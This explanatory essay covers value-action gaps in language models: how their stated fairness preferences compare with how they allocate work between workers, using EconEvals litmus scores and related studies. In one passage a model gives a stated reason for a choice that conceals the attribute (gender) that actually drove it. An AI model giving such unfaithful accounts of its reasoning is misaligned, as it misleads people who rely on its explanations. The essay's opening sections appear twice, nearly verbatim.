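# Value-action gaps in large language models: stated fairness preferences and actual allocations of work

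## Stated preferences, choices and the meaning of fairness in allocating work

A value-action gap in a large language model is a mismatch between the preferences the model states when asked about its values and the choices it makes when the same matter comes up in a concrete case. Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, and people now also use them to make decisions, including how to allocate work. Work allocation is well suited to studying these gaps because a manager usually wants both high output and even treatment, which often conflict, and because researchers can measure how the model divides the work and compare the result with its stated preferences.

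Suppose a model manages two workers, Ana and Ben. Every morning two jobs arrive, a large one of 8 units and a small one of 4. Ana can finish 8 units in a day and Ben can finish 4. Any work left unfinished in the evening is lost. Each worker earns $10 for every unit in their assigned job, whether or not they finish it. If the model gives Ana the large job and Ben the small one, they finish both, the firm gets 12 units, and Ana earns $80 to Ben's $40. If the model swaps the jobs, Ana finishes by midday, Ben gets halfway through his, the firm gets 8 units, and Ben earns $80 to Ana's $40.

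Over ten days without a swap, the firm gets 120 units, Ana earns $800 and Ben earns $400. With five swaps, they earn $600 each and the firm gets 100 units. Each swap up to the fifth reduces output by 4 units and narrows the pay gap by $80, so the model has to choose a point between full output and equal pay. The conflict arises because pay is tied to the job. A manager who could set wages freely would give Ana the large job every day and pay each of them $60 a day. EconEvals, a set of economic tests for language models, puts models in roughly this position round after round, without letting them set wages.

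When the same model is asked, in general terms, whether equal pay matters more than total output, its answer is a stated preference. The preference an observer infers from the number of swaps the model makes is a revealed preference. A model has a value-action gap if it says equal pay matters more but never swaps, or if it says output matters more but swaps five times.

### From shoppers to language models

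Economists drew this distinction long before anyone could apply it to software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, with no reference to mental states. In 1948 he developed the idea under the name of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for A. If the same shopper later buys B when A is still affordable, no fixed strict ranking of the baskets fits both purchases. The inference depends on knowing what else was on offer, so Ana's $80 and Ben's $40 reveal something about their manager only if the manager could have chosen differently.

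Samuelson's method would matter less if people did what they said they would do. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they actually pay. A 2001 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. That average exaggerates the typical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real question. It found a mean ratio of hypothetical to actual payment of 2.60 but a median of 1.35, because a few extreme cases, one of them above 25, pulled the mean up. The bias is smaller still for consumer goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt,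 2019) pooled 77 studies and found an average bias of 21%. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 131 studies and found less bias where people chose among described options and where researchers warned them about the bias beforehand.

All of that concerns prices. On fairness itself the human evidence is thinner and, I think it is safe to say, odder.

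## Stated preferences, choices and the meaning of fairness in allocating work

A value-action gap in a large language model is a mismatch between the preferences the model states when asked about its values and the choices it makes in a concrete case involving those values. Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce written replies, and people now also use them to make decisions, including how to allocate work. Work allocation is well suited to studying these gaps because managers usually want both high output and even treatment, these goals often conflict, and researchers can compare the numbers in an allocation with the model's stated preferences.

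Suppose a model manages two workers, Ana and Ben. Every morning two jobs arrive, a large one of 8 units and a small one of 4. Ana can finish 8 units in a day and Ben can finish 4. Any work left unfinished in the evening is lost. The firm pays each worker $10 for every unit in their job, finished or not. If the model gives Ana the large job and Ben the small one, they finish both, the firm gets 12 units, and Ana earns $80 to Ben's $40. If the model swaps the jobs, Ana finishes hers by midday, Ben gets halfway through his, the firm gets 8 units, and Ben earns $80 to Ana's $40.

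Over ten days without a swap, the firm gets 120 units, Ana earns $800 and Ben earns $400. With five swaps, they earn $600 each and the firm gets 100 units. Each swap up to the fifth reduces output by 4 units and narrows the pay gap by $80, so the model has to choose how much output to give up for more equal pay. This conflict exists because pay is tied to the job. A manager free to set wages could give Ana the large job every day and pay both workers $60 a day. EconEvals, a set of economic tests for language models, includes a repeated version of this problem in which equal pay reduces revenue.

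When the same model is asked in general terms whether equal pay matters more than total output, its answer is a stated preference. The preference an observer infers from the number of swaps it makes is a revealed preference. The model has a value-action gap if its answer puts equal pay first but it never swaps, or if its answer puts output first but it swaps five times.

### From shoppers to language models

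Economists drew this distinction long before anyone could apply it to software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, with no reference to mental states. In 1948 he developed the idea under the name "revealed preference". A shopper who buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more reveals a preference for A. If the same shopper later buys B when A is affordable, no fixed strict ranking of the baskets fits both purchases. The inference depends on knowing what else was on offer, so Ana's $80 and Ben's $40 are evidence about their manager's preferences only if the manager could have chosen differently.

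The distinction matters because people do not always do what they say they would. Researchers use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they actually pay. In 2001, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average, but the typical overstatement is smaller. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) included only studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real question. They found a median ratio of 1.35, but a few extreme cases, one of them above 25, raised the mean to 2.60. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) pooled 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and found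 an average bias of 21%. Penn and Hu (2018) drew on 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias* and found that choice experiments, in which people pick among described options, help to reduce the bias.

There is less human evidence on fairness itself than on prices, and the form of the gap is less clear. In *Imagine being a nice guy*, Bühren and Kundt (2015) had 150 students in Hamburg make three choices about small sums for themselves and a stranger, each between an equal split and an unequal one. Some students received the money, while others only imagined it. Choices fitted an egalitarian pattern for 48.6% of the students who imagined the money and 27.5% of those who received it. The share who chose the equal split all three times, even where it cost them money, was 21.4% with imagined money and 2.5% with real money.

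A larger online experiment found a much weaker effect in the same direction. *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2024) asked 1,195 people in the UK to divide £1 with another participant. Average giving was about 42% and hardly differed between real and imaginary money. Equal splits were 6 to 10 percentage points more common with imaginary money in nearly all the comparisons, mostly because fewer people gave everything away, while selfish choices were about as frequent either way. So people seem to choose equal splits more often when no money is at stake, but they are not necessarily more generous.

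That is probably the closest human parallel to a model that states a preference for equality but allocates work unequally, though it isn't very close. The participants were dividing money between themselves and someone else. A model that assigns jobs to Ana and Ben receives no wage, so the cost of being fair can't explain its gap in the same way.

Researchers also dispute what counts as a language model's revealed preference. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) define a model's stated preference as the principle it favours in answer to a general question, and its revealed preference as the principle its choice favours in a specific scenario. For instance, they ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then put the model in control of a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. A deviation occurs when the dominant principle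 changes between the general question and the scenario.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the car example is as hypothetical as the general question, because the model had no reason to think the choice was real. In their own experiments, a model chooses between two tasks and then has to do the one it picked. By that standard, ValueActionLens, a questionnaire that compares models' stated values with the actions they select, doesn't measure revealed preferences either.

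The objection is a good one against using a vignette to predict a deployed model's behaviour, but it is weaker for allocation. A model that schedules ten days of work for an imaginary Ana and Ben does the manager's whole task, except that nobody gets paid. The wider usage of "revealed preference", which covers any preference an observer infers from choices in concrete cases, therefore seems workable here, as long as one keeps track of whether the choice had consequences.

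### Efficiency and the standards of fairness

Efficiency is the total output or benefit that an allocation produces, however people share it. Ana and Ben's most efficient schedule is the one with no swaps. Pareto optimality is a weaker condition, which an allocation meets if no change could benefit someone without harming someone else. An allocation with the highest total always meets it, but so do many others. If the workers in the example care only about pay, every possible number of swaps is Pareto-optimal, because any change takes money from one of them. Pareto optimality therefore rules out waste but doesn't resolve the conflict between output and equal pay.

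Four standards of fairness come up repeatedly in research on division:

- Equality of outcome asks for the smallest possible difference between the best-off and the worst-off person. When each person's own valuation is the measure, economists call this equitability.
- An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own.
- Proportionality requires that each of *n* people receive a share worth at least 1/*n* of what the whole lot is worth to them.
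- The maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives a small example of how easily these diverge. A manager divides three indivisible goods between two people and may leave a good unused. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 at 35, 40 and 25.

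| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each | Total | Satisfies | Violates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good 3 | good 1 | 35, 35 | 70 | equality | envy-freeness, maximin, Pareto optimality |
| good 1 | good 2 | 45, 40 | 85 | envy-freeness | equality, maximin, Pareto optimality |
| good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | 110 | maximin, Pareto optimality | equality, envy-freeness, highest total |
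| goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | 80, 40 | 120 | highest total, Pareto optimality | equality, envy-freeness, maximin |

In the third row, person 1 values their own good at 45 and the other person's pair at 55, so person 1 is envious. Still, no other division gives the worse-off person more than 45. The divisions in the first two rows achieve equality or freedom from envy by discarding a good. No possible division is proportional, because a share worth 50 to person 1 must contain at least two goods, which leaves person 2 with at most one good, worth no more than 40 to them.

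The standards also differ in what a manager has to know. Equality, maximin and the total all compare or add different people's numbers, which assumes that 45 means the same thing to each person. Envy-freeness and proportionality only compare bundles using each person's own valuations. When the goods are jobs, dollars provide a common scale, but they leave out how tiring or dull the job is.

Hosseini and Khanna write that no single axiom of fairness is universally accepted. In the experiments they review, people also weighed need and merit when they knew who the recipients were.

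### One word, several schedules

"Fair" has an even looser meaning in ordinary talk about work. The example of Ana and Ben can illustrate what the model should do under each common meaning.

If fairness means equal pay, the model should swap five times. It should never swap if fairness means equal workload, measured in hours, because both workers get a full day without swaps and a swap sends Ana home at midday. It should also never swap if fairness means reward by contribution, because both workers earn $10 per finished unit without swaps, while on a swapped day Ben earns $20 and Ana still earns $10.

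Equal opportunity is harder to define. It could mean tossing a coin every morning for the large job. Each worker's expected pay would then be $600, but ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time, so actual pay would usually be unequal. Equal opportunity could also mean applying the same rule to everyone. If the rule is that whoever can finish the large job gets it, Ana gets it every day.

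A model might state that it puts fairness before efficiency, never swap, and still be consistent if by fairness it meant reward by contribution, because the fair schedule would then also be the efficient one. An observer who took fairness to mean equal pay would record a large value-action gap where there was only a difference in definition. The same observer could also miss a real gap by judging a model fair because it swaps five times, even if it had just endorsed pay by results. Asking "Would you give up 20 units of output so that Ana and Ben earn the same?" instead of "Do you value fairness?" avoids most of these mistakes because it names the standard.

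### What "preference" means here

In this context, saying that a language model has a preference means that it tends to produce one kind of choice over another across many similar cases. Wang and colleagues use the word in this sense and set aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure. Stated preferences are also regularities in a model's outputs. A sentence about valuing equality is an output just as a work schedule is, and there is no obvious reason to treat the sentence as an introspective report.

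Philosophers of economics have argued over the same point for human beings. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes behaviourism as the view that preferences merely redescribe behaviour, and defends mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena and behaviour is evidence of them. Measuring a value-action gap requires only the behaviourist reading, because it shows that two kinds of output disagree without establishing which of them, if either, is the true preference. What the model "really" values is a mentalist question, and answering it requires more evidence than the gap itself.

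Francesco Guala rejects both readings and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs. Whether or not his account is right, the dependence on beliefs is a practical problem for allocation studies. A model that divides the large jobs evenly might favour equal pay, or it might not have worked out that Ana is faster, and the ten-day record would be the same in both cases. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can tell the model how fast each worker is, or instruct it to maximise output and see whether it can.

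A regularity in a model's choices also has to survive irrelevant changes before it counts as a preference. Wang and colleagues found in forced-choice experiments (two options, no neutral answer) that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position, so they had to randomise the order and correct for the bias. A scheduling model with the same bias might give the large job to whichever worker is listed first. It would appear to prioritise efficiency if Ana were at the top of the list, but would swap every day if Ben were.

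## How a stated preference can be compared with an allocation

The model that manages Ana and Ben might endorse equal pay in general, approve a schedule that somebody else drew up, or write in its notes that it is about to even out the wages. Someone might also order it to pay both workers equally. Researchers have compared each of these with what a model does next, and they tend to call any mismatch a gap or a misalignment, although a mismatch means something different in each case.

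### Four comparisons

The most common method compares the principle a model endorses in general with the choice it makes in a concrete scenario. Gu and colleagues ask a model each general question in ten paraphrases and count how often it picks each principle. They then give it several versions of a concrete scenario, changing one feature at a time, and count how often it picks the option that fits the same principle. They ask every question in a new chat because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers in the same chat.

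The comparison is weakest where it links an answer option to a principle. GPT answers yes to a general question about whether employees should be paid based on how much they contribute. In the scenario, a colleague who contributed 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses, and GPT has to choose whether his reason is that performance is hard to measure or that he wants more money. It chooses money. When GPT is the one who contributed less, it chooses the answer about measurement, and Gu and colleagues record a deviation from pay by contribution. But both answers explain the demand without allocating a bonus. GPT explained the demand more kindly when it was its own, and a model could do that while still paying everyone by results. A schedule of jobs is better evidence because it determines pay, which is what the principle is about.

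Researchers can also ask a model to judge a finished allocation and compare its judgement with the allocation it makes itself. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) casts the model as one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Some prompts ask whether the pirate finds their share acceptable. Others ask whether the pirate would keep it or swap with someone else, and the researchers count a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share is fair. Hosseini and Khanna instead had models divide the goods, and the models rarely chose equal divisions.

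Those two studies can't be compared directly to show a gap, because a pirate judges their own share while a planner sets other people's. Calling a division "acceptable" also means only that it meets a minimum. Ana and Ben's manager could accept every schedule from no swaps to five and then submit the one with no swaps, without contradiction. There would be a clear mismatch if a model submitted a schedule and then, still in the role of manager, rejected the same schedule when someone else proposed it. The two pirate questions aren't interchangeable either, since a pirate can find a share acceptable and still want a better one.

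What a model writes while it works is closer to its actions. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) has models assign workers to jobs over many periods, with high revenue and equal pay as conflicting goals, and gives them a tool for keeping notes. A reader can check each intention declared in the notes against the assignment that follows. In one printed sample, the model planned in its notes to give jobs of size 94, 85, 6 and 5 to workers W1, W2, W3 and W4, and it made exactly that assignment.

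The reasons in the notes are harder to check. According to the notes, W1 gets the largest job for having earned the least, and W2 gets the next largest for being highly productive. But W2 had also earned the second-least. A manager who cared only about equalizing pay by giving larger jobs to those who had earned less would have submitted the same assignment, so W2's productivity may not have influenced it.

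Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of models' notes assumes that the notes faithfully describe the reasoning. Gu and colleagues describe a case where a model's explanation did not. Playing Peter, GPT preferred a very attractive partner to a higher-earning one. Playing Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it preferred the higher earner. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, although the pattern of choices pointed to gender as the cause. GPT gave this explanation after choosing, but the same test, changing one attribute and keeping the others fixed, also works for intentions declared beforehand. To find out whether productivity mattered for W2, a researcher could rerun the period with W2 as the highest earner so far and see who gets the job of size 85.

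The remaining comparison is between an instruction and its result. Fish and colleagues tell a model that its goal is to ensure equal pay, then measure the pay gap. A model that fails either couldn't do the task or didn't follow the instruction. It hasn't gone against a value it stated, because the goal came from someone else. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, combined an instruction with a stated preference. They put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and had it choose between actions in moral dilemmas. This did not reliably bring choices closer to the ranking, and for many models it moved them further away, so the mismatch can't have arisen merely because the ranking was missing from the prompt.

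### The litmus score

To compare an allocation with a statement about efficiency and equality, one has to locate it between the two. The litmus score in EconEvals does this with two totals from each run: the company's revenue, R, and the pay gap, G, which is the difference between the highest-paid and the lowest-paid worker. Let R₀ and G₀ be the totals for the most equal allocation possible, and R₁ and G₁ those for the most efficient one. Write ΔR for R₁ − R₀ and ΔG for G₁ − G₀. Then

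score = ((R − R₀) × ΔR + (G − G₀) × ΔG) / (ΔR² + ΔG²)

On a graph of revenue against pay gap, the formula projects the model's result at a right angle onto the straight line from the most equal allocation to the most efficient one, and measures how far along that line it lands. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

For example, suppose one worker has productivity 1 and a faster one has productivity 3. Each of four periods has a job of size 8 and a job of size 2. A job's revenue is its size times the worker's productivity, and the worker's pay equals the job's size. If the faster worker does the large job, the period's revenue is 3 × 8 + 1 × 2 = 26. If the slower worker does it, revenue is 14.

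| Periods in which the faster worker gets the large job | Revenue | Pay gap | Litmus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 104 | 24 | 1 |
| 3 | 92 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 2 (alternating) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| 0 | 56 | 24 | 0 |

Alternating is the most equal schedule, so ΔR and ΔG are both 24. Three periods out of four gives (12 × 24 + 12 × 24) / (24² + 24²) = 576 / 1152 = 0.5.

In the bottom row, always giving the large job to the slower worker produces the lowest revenue and the widest pay gap, yet it gets the same score as perfect equality because the lost revenue lowers the score exactly as much as the pay gap raises it. A score of 0 is therefore evidence of a preference for equality only if the pay gap is small.

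The score also depends on the units used. Revenue and the pay gap vary over equal ranges in the illustration, but not in EconEvals. A rough calculation from its published settings (four workers with productivities of 1, 7, 13 and 19, thirty periods, and jobs with an average size of 60) gives a ΔR of about 32,000 and a ΔG of about 3,300. Because the formula squares these ranges, the pay gap has only about 1% of the weight, and the score almost entirely measures how much extra revenue the model collected. This hardly matters for allocations close to the line, because revenue and the pay gap rise together there.

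### Why a stated weight is not a predicted score

If a model's stated weights are 20% for efficiency and 80% for equality, its litmus score will not necessarily be 0.2.

Weights usually mean that the decision-maker maximises a weighted sum, here w × revenue − (1 − w) × pay gap. If a model states a preference of "20% efficiency", w is 0.2 and alternating is worth 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 0 = 16. Giving the faster worker the large job three times is worth 18.4 − 9.6 = 8.8, and always doing so is worth 20.8 − 19.2 = 1.6. A model that follows its stated weights should therefore alternate, for a score of 0. The predicted score is 0 for any w below 0.5 and 1 for any w above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three schedules are worth 40.

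This happens because every step away from equality offers the same trade, 12 more revenue for 12 more pay gap, so a model that accepts it once should accept it every time. Fish and colleagues estimated that the best available combinations in their own test, EconEvals, also lie close to a straight line, so a fixed weight would usually pick one end there too. But revenue in that test varies about ten times as much as the pay gap, which moves the tipping point to near w = 0.09. A model that applied its 20% to the raw dollar amounts should therefore choose full efficiency, a score of 1, although the same statement predicts 0 in the illustration. Expressing revenue and the pay gap as shares of their ranges would bring the tipping point back to about 0.5, but we can't tell from the statement alone which version the model meant.

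A deliberate compromise makes sense for a decision-maker whose objection to a pay gap grows faster than the gap itself. If the model maximises revenue minus (pay gap)²/24, the three schedules are worth 80, 86 and 80, so the compromise scores highest. A percentage can't express that kind of preference. It would be better to show the model the three pairs of totals and ask which it prefers, because each answer corresponds to a definite score.

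Fish and colleagues use litmus scores mainly to rank models, and they don't conclude from a model's score of 0.69 that it prefers efficiency in every context.

### Agreement, distance and rank

Studies that cover many values or many cases need a summary figure, and the choice of figure can change the conclusion.

The simplest comparison is an agreement rate. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, ask a model how far it agrees with a value, have it choose between an action that fits the value and one that goes against it, and reduce both results to "agree" or "disagree". Suppose a model rejects two of ten values in its statements and two in its actions, but only one value is rejected in both. Statement and action match for eight values, so the agreement rate is 80%. Shen and colleagues instead report an F1 score, which leaves out the cases where both results are "agree".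 It is twice the number of shared rejections divided by the total number of rejections in statements and actions, which here is 2 / 4 = 0.5. This is how GPT-4o-mini could have a mismatch in only 15.48% of cases but an alignment rate of 0.564. Reading 0.564 as plain agreement would wrongly imply a mismatch in almost half the cases.

Comparing only the most common answers can also hide how divided the answers are. In an example from Han and colleagues, three of four people accept their share, while a model accepts all four times. Agreement is 75% when individual answers are compared but 100% when only the most common answers are compared. The same would happen if the people's four answers were instead one model's replies to four paraphrases of the question.

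Reducing answers to two categories also discards the strength of the preference. Gu and colleagues count a model as deviating if it picks equal pay in six of ten general answers and four of ten concrete ones, because its majority answer changed. They don't count a model that drops from ten to six, although its answers changed twice as much.

A distance measure keeps that information. For the two models just described, the absolute differences are 0.2 and 0.4. Gu and colleagues also calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to a shift towards an answer that was rare before. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.02, and a rise from 10% to 20% gives 0.04. If a model gives one answer to every general question and the other to even one concrete question, the divergence is infinite. Gu and colleagues interpret GPT's higher average divergence as a deeper change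 in its internal reasoning than in Gemini's, but their data can't support that, because both measures are calculated from the same counts of answers.

Distances have a further problem when the two scores measure different things. Shen and colleagues subtract one normalised score from the other. The statement score averages ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while the action score averages choices between two actions. Suppose a model mildly favours equal pay, at 0.6 on the scale, and picks the equal-pay action every time, for a score of 1. The distance is 0.4, but the model hasn't contradicted itself, because even a mild preference is reason enough to pick the same option every time.

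Rank correlation avoids the problem of scale by comparing only the order. Mahajan and colleagues rank 16 values by how often a model favours each in abstract pairs, rank them again by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and calculate Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They drop neutral answers first, which changes the results considerably. Suppose a model ranks equality, efficiency, honesty and privacy in that order, but its choices reverse only the first two. The correlation is still 0.8, and with 16 values and a single reversal between neighbours, it is 0.997. Yet that reversal could be the only thing that matters for predicting how the model will divide jobs between Ana and Ben.

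The models' rank order also doesn't show how large their scores are. If three models state efficiency weights of 20%, 40% and 60% and get litmus scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the rank correlation between stated weight and score is perfect, even though all three allocate work almost equally.

### Competence and consistency

To check that a wide pay gap isn't just due to a lack of skill, Fish and colleagues run the same task with one goal at a time. The efficiency part of their competency score is the revenue a model earns when told to maximise revenue, divided by the highest possible revenue. For the equality part, they divide the pay gap the model leaves when told to equalise pay by the largest possible gap, then subtract the result from 1. The competency score is the average of the two parts.

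In the illustration, a model told to maximise revenue scores 92 / 104, or 0.88, if it gets one period wrong, whereas a model told to equalise pay leaves a gap of 12 and scores only 0.5 after one such error. The average can therefore conceal how well a model can pursue the goal it endorsed and then missed. If a model endorsed equality but allocated for efficiency, its equality score is the relevant one.

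Without the competency check, random assignment can look like a preference for equality. In the illustration, an allocator that flips a coin in every period averages a litmus score of 0.19, which would suggest a fairly strong preference. Under the EconEvals settings, with thirty periods and four workers, chance differences between workers tend to even out. A rough calculation for random assignment under those settings gives an average litmus score of about 0.05 and a reliability score (1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores across runs) of about 0.9. Judged by those two scores alone, random assignment would look consistently egalitarian. Its competency score would be roughly 0.75, well below the 0.9 that nearly all the models reached.

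A competency score of 0.9 is fairly easy to reach, though. Fish and colleagues tested two crude rules, one of which just gives larger jobs to whoever has earned less so far, and both always scored above 0.9. A model that does well on each goal separately might also do poorly on a task that combines them. To check for this, they measured how far each two-goal result fell short of the best available combinations, and this measure agreed closely with the competency score (R² = 0.87).

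Competent models can still be inconsistent. Claude 4.1 Opus had a competency score of 0.97 and an average litmus score of 0.19, but each run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Its reliability score was 0.65, on a scale where even a model that scored 0 in half its runs and 1 in the other half would get 0.5. The runs used 18 different sets of job sizes, which may account for some of the spread. Even so, a stated preference for equality would fit some runs and conflict with others, and it would be impossible to tell which from the average alone.

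Stated preferences also need to be checked for consistency across paraphrases. If a model endorses equal pay in only five of ten paraphrases, it has no consistent stated preference for its allocations to contradict. Neutral answers cause a related problem. Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, even though the questions allowed only two options.

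## A repeated experiment: assigning tasks when equal pay costs revenue

EconEvals, by Fish and colleagues, includes a version of Ana and Ben's problem called the Efficiency versus Equality test. A model manages four workers over 30 periods, and equal pay costs the company about 30% of the revenue it could have earned. The test is one of several litmus tests, which measure how a model resolves a conflict that has no right answer. The 2025 results covered three models, and the February 2026 version covers 16.

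### How the test works

Each period takes place in a new chat with the same instructions and tools. The model can look up what happened in earlier periods, read notes it wrote to itself and add new ones. The chat ends when the model submits an assignment. Only the history and the notes carry over, so to follow a plan to give one worker small jobs now and large ones later, the model must write the plan down or work it out again from the history.

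Suppose four workers have the published productivities of 1, 7, 13 and 19, and the jobs have sizes 94, 85, 6 and 5. If the most productive worker gets the largest job, the next most productive the next largest, and so on, revenue is 19 × 94 + 13 × 85 + 7 × 6 + 1 × 5 = 2,938. In the opposite order, it is 862. A manager who wants equal pay has to give everyone the large jobs equally often. With jobs like these, revenue would then average 1,900 per period, 35% below the maximum.

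The model has to infer the workers' productivities from earlier results. If revenue is the sum of size times productivity across the workers, four periods with suitably different assignments are enough to work out all four productivities, even from total revenue alone. A model that assigned jobs at random for four periods and then maximised revenue for the other 26 would get a litmus score of about 0.87. Learning can therefore explain a score slightly below 1, but not one near 0.

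In the prompt, Fish and colleagues tell the model that it has two conflicting goals, which their March 2025 slides give as "maximizing the company's revenue and minimizing differences between the workers' total pay". They don't say how to weigh them. For the competency runs, they name only one of the goals. They ran the models on the same 18 randomly generated instances, which makes the comparison fairer.

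### What the models did

Fifteen of the 16 models scored below 0.35, which means they leaned towards equal pay. The figures below express litmus scores as sums of money, which are easier to judge. They are rough calculations from the published settings, for allocations on the straight line between the most equal result and the most efficient one.

| Litmus score | Total revenue | Pay gap | Share of the highest revenue given up |
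| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72,000 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 80,000 | 825 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88,000 | 1,650 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 96,000 | 2,475 | 8% |
| 1 | 104,000 | 3,300 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.01, so they gave up practically all the extra revenue available. GPT-5 scored 0.23 and gave up about 24% of the highest possible revenue. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 0.69, gave up less than a fifth (about 10%). A fifth is a lot for a manager working on behalf of a company to give up.

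Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Opus both came out in November 2025, so a tendency of newer models to favor revenue can't explain the difference between them. They are among the newest models tested. No scores seem to be available for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether those models also lean towards equality.

Small differences between scores are weak evidence that the models differ. Twelve of the 16 models had a reliability score of at least 0.80, which means a standard deviation of at most 0.20. With 18 runs, the average for such a model is accurate to within about 0.1. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's lead is far larger than that. A difference of 0.05 between two other models could easily be noise, although running both on the same instances removes some of that noise.

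Claude 4.1 Opus's runs split about as they would if three were near full efficiency and 15 near full equality. The model's notes could cause such a split. If the model decides in the first period to put revenue first and writes this down, every later chat starts from that decision. A researcher could test this by copying the first notes from an efficient run into a new run of an instance that had ended in near-equal pay. If the new run turned out efficient, the early notes would matter more than the job sizes.

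### Did the models choose equality?

Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a competency score of at least 0.90. In their slides, Fish and colleagues argue that if a model succeeds at each goal separately, its behaviour when given both goals can count as a deliberate choice.

However, a threshold of 0.90 is an especially weak test of whether a model can maximise revenue. Equal pay costs only about 30% of revenue, so a model that equalised pay when ordered to maximise revenue would still collect about 70% of the maximum. If it also equalised pay perfectly when ordered to, its competency score would be the average of 0.70 and 1, or 0.85. To score 0.90, a model has to collect at least 80% of the maximum when ordered to maximise revenue, but it may then gain only a third of the revenue that equal pay gives up. For a model that barely reaches 0.90, a low litmus score could therefore partly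 reflect difficulty with the revenue goal. Claude 4.1 Opus's competency score of 0.97 means that it collected at least 94% of the maximum under those orders, gaining about four fifths of the revenue that equal pay gives up, so it could have collected far more than it did in its egalitarian runs.

The June 2025 version of the paper has better evidence. In it, Fish and colleagues compared each model's behaviour under both goals with its behaviour under the equality goal alone.

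| Model | Litmus score with both goals | Litmus score with the equality goal alone | Competency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

That version labels the last column "reliability", but the February 2026 version uses that word for consistency between runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71 in that column, about what random assignment would score, so its litmus score of 0.33 is poor evidence that it gave revenue more weight than the other two did.

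Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores differed significantly (p < 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference), but GPT-4o's did not. Adding revenue as a goal therefore shifted Claude's allocations somewhat. It may not have shifted GPT-4o's at all, though 18 instances are too few to conclude from a non-significant difference that GPT-4o ignored revenue. Fish and colleagues describe Claude's behaviour as more of a "middle ground" between the goals. That is true compared with GPT-4o, but Claude's score of 0.16 is still much closer to equality than to the middle of the scale.

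A model could score near 0 for several reasons. It might ignore revenue, or it might weigh both goals and accept a 30% loss of revenue for equal pay. It might also treat equal pay as a requirement and pursue revenue only as far as that requirement allows. All three models would submit much the same assignments and could pass the competency check.

Varying how much revenue equal pay costs would help to tell them apart. With the four jobs from the earlier example, productivities of 9, 10, 10 and 11 would reduce the cost from 35% of revenue to about 4%, while productivities of 1, 1, 1 and 37 would raise it to about 47%. A model that weighs the goals against each other should equalise pay less strictly once the cost is high enough. If a model equalised pay just as strictly at 47% as at 4%, revenue probably didn't count for much in its decision. It could still have a very strong preference for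 equality, so the test would work better with a wide range of costs than with two.

The equality goal came from the prompt. When revenue was the only goal, the models with high competency scores collected most of the revenue they could, which requires a wide pay gap. Scores near 0 therefore show how a model interprets an instruction to pursue both goals at once, which it might do by guessing what the company wants. They don't mean that the model would equalise pay without being asked.

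### Prompts, reasoning and political slant

Fish and colleagues kept their prompts simple and neutral to compare models fairly, and they expect companies to use more specific ones. They checked whether their results hold under different prompts only in their test of patience, where a model answers single questions about choosing between $100 now and a larger sum later. In the allocation test, a change of wording could affect the notes in the first period and then every later period, so a robust result on patience is weak evidence that the allocation results are robust too.

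Further runs could change the prompt to name equal pay before revenue, leave out the word "conflicting", or ask the model to limit pay differences instead of minimising them. In the current prompt, the pay gap has an obvious target of zero, whereas the model has to work out the highest possible revenue. A model that tends to complete whichever goals it can might equalise pay for that reason alone.

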